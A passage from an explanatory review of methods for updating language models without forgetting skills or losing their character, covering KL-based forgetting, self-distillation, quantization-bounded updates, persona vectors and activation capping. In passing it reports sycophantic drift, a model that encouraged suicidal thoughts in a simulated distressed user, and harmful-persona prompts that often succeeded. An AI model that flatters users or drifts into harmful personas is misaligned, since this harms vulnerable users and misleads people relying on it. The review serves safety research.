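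Suppose the network gives one such picture a probability of 0.4 for "4", 0.1 for "8", and the remaining 0.5 for the odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence from this new distribution to the old one is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the network were instead trained to label every such picture "8", the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Both networks would be perfectly accurate, but the second would have moved much further from the original. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that rescaling always gives the nearest distribution with no wrong answers. They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest perfect solution the model can represent.

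In the digit experiment, divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34 to 58%, depending on the measure, including when each change was weighted by its importance, as in elastic weight consolidation. In language models, divergence accounted for 71%.

The researchers also calculated which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from the answers used in training, not from reinforcement learning itself. They then used chemistry questions to test whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it learns from wrong answers. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, while a method that compared other people's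 right and wrong answers did about as badly as supervised training.

This helps less when only one answer is correct. To follow the news rule, a model has to change its outputs a lot on the training prompts, because the rule contradicts answers it was confident about. Usama and Qadir tried a KL penalty on those prompts that was 25 times stronger than usual. In one run on Qwen, it cut leakage to 2.1% but roughly halved the number of articles refiled. In another, the model learned the rule, but leakage was 6.8%. Anchoring avoids this conflict by restraining the model on other prompts.

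The evidence in *RL's Razor* also concerns skills, not refusals or tone. The paper does not establish why a large shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many operators have only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. The student receives a question and writes an answer. The teacher receives the question and a worked example, then computes the probability it would have given to each word in the student's answer and to the alternatives to that word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

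The method depends on a model's ability to learn from an example in its context window. On a test of software tools, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool call for 42% of requests without an example and for 100% with the matching example. The model given the example, which serves as the teacher, also stayed closer to the original model than a copy trained by supervised learning did, with a distance of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26.

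The researchers trained Qwen on three tasks separately. The table gives accuracy on each new task, followed by the average on six older benchmarks.

| Method | Chemistry: new, old | Tool use: new, old | Medicine: new, old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1%, 65.5% | 42.9%, 65.5% | 30.1%, 65.5% |
| Supervised | 66.2%, 53.4% | 63.2%, 56.0% | 35.5%, 60.2% |
| Supervised, then repaired | 66.0%, 60.2% | 63.1%, 63.7% | 35.6%, 62.6% |
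| Self-distillation | 70.2%, 64.5% | 70.6%, 65.4% | 40.2%, 65.4% |

After the supervised training had finished, the repair distilled the original model's behaviour on general prompts. It recovered much, but not all, of what the model had forgotten.

In all three cases, models trained with self-distillation learned more and forgot less than those given supervised training. However, the average does not show that self-distillation on the chemistry task lowered the model's score for following instructions from 74.3% to 66.8%. Supervised training lowered it to 35.3%. When the researchers taught one model all three tasks in turn, it largely kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with supervised training it lost them as soon as it started the next task.

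Self-distillation can also teach facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the self-distilled model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for a supervised one. On questions that depended on the new facts without mentioning them directly, the self-distilled model scored 98% and the supervised one 80%. A model given the right article to read scored 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the indirect ones, so retrieval was still slightly better.

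The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and takes four times as long. It did worse than supervised training on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from the examples. The student can also pick up the teacher's habits, such as opening with "Based on the text" when there is no text. The researchers also struggled to make large changes of manner, such as turning a model that answered directly into one that wrote out its reasoning.

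The teacher is a slowly moving average of the student, because the student learned less from a frozen teacher, and training was unstable when the teacher was an identical copy of the student. After many updates, the teacher may have drifted too, so an operator still has to compare each candidate with the original model. Self-distillation also includes no check that its examples are true.

### Keeping the released file identical

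*In-Cell Learning*, a 2026 technical report, limits how far each weight can move. Developers often release models in a low-precision format to save memory. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and a scale shared by a block of weights converts the code into a number. Suppose neighbouring codes stand for 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, so a weight can move within that interval without changing the file.

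In-cell learning keeps every change inside these intervals. The weight that the model uses is

stored weight + M · tanh(u),

where training adjusts u, and M is the largest move that stays within the interval in both directions. Since tanh(u) always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out. The operator keeps the update in a separate file and can restore the released model exactly by subtracting it.

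This method taught published versions of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 83 to 99% of a set of real facts. Every constrained weight still rounded to its original code.

The guarantee covers the released file and an exact rollback, but not the answers people get, because they use the model with the update added. The paper does not claim that the original test results still apply to the updated model. In one test, the researchers took an update whose training had failed and moved every weight back inside its interval. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was still about 2.1 million, while a working model scored between 11 and 29. Small changes to billions of weights can therefore combine to ruin a model.

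Successful updates also had drawbacks. Over one series of six tasks, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 points. Replay helped the model remember earlier tasks. After five later updates, retention of the first task was 84.8% with replay and 19.3% without it. But new tasks became harder to learn. In one series with an 8-billion-parameter model, the initial score on a new task fell by about half between the first task and the last.

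Each update leaves less room for further change inside the intervals. Developers can restore that room by rounding the updated weights into a new file, but this file will differ from the one they released. For the university, the method would make a rollback very reliable, but staff would still have to run the full regression suite on each candidate.

### Holding character steady through internal activity

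Other methods act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent a trait such as sycophancy as a direction in those numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a program computes a persona vector from a description of the trait. The program collects activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that do not, and the vector is the difference between the two averages.

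Developers can use the vector to monitor a model, or subtract it while the model answers to suppress the trait. They can also add it during fine-tuning. If the training data reward flattery, adding the flattery vector already makes the model's answers more flattering, so the weights need to change less in that direction. Developers then leave the vector out when the model is in use.

Suppressing a bad trait may not produce the good behaviour that should replace it. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model challenged users who needed it 16% of the time, and subtracting a sycophancy vector raised this to only 20%. A vector built from examples of constructive disagreement raised it to 39%, but unwarranted challenges also rose, from 1% to 5%. The experiment steered a model after training, so it does not show how well adding a vector during training prevents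 drift.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations that represents the assistant's character as a whole. They asked three models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and recorded the activations. The Assistant Axis runs from a model's average activation across the roles to its average activation across ordinary replies.

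Researchers simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

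Activation capping limits this movement. At chosen layers of the model, a program applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the direction of the assistant. A position of 7 stays as it is. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the average position of an ordinary reply.

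They tested capping on conversational drift in a few case studies, including the one about suicide, where it reduced the harm. They measured it more systematically on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. Before capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%.

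These tests concern movement within a conversation, so they do not show whether capping would hold a model's character steady through a series of weight updates. An update could move the axis or change what counts as an ordinary position on it. An operator would at least have to measure the axis and the threshold again for every candidate. A threshold can also fail without an update. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set in English did not transfer to other languages.

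Capping might also interfere with good answers. Lu and colleagues found that requests for creative writing in a particular voice moved models away from the assistant end, though such requests are usually harmless. Their benchmarks tested instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, but not creative writing.

### Repeating the character training

The AI safety researchers who argue for bounded and legible updates also suggest repeating, after release, some of the character training that teaches an assistant what to value and how to treat people. A company that updated its model every day on users' reactions could add a small amount of this training before each new version went out. The researchers report no experiment testing the idea.

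The replay results make the idea plausible, since repeating old material helped models keep facts and skills. But character training also updates the weights, so it could have its own side effects. The evidence on anchor prompts also suggests that examples from short conversations might not protect an assistant's behaviour during long tasks with tools. Old examples could also undo a lesson that the operator wanted. If the university had taught its assistant to stop refusing harmless questions about how the university calculates marks, repeating the original training every day might bring the refusals back.

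A fair test would give two copies of an assistant the same month of updates, with character training added to only one. Researchers would then compare what the copies refuse, how honest they are with users who want agreement, and how much each learned from the updates.
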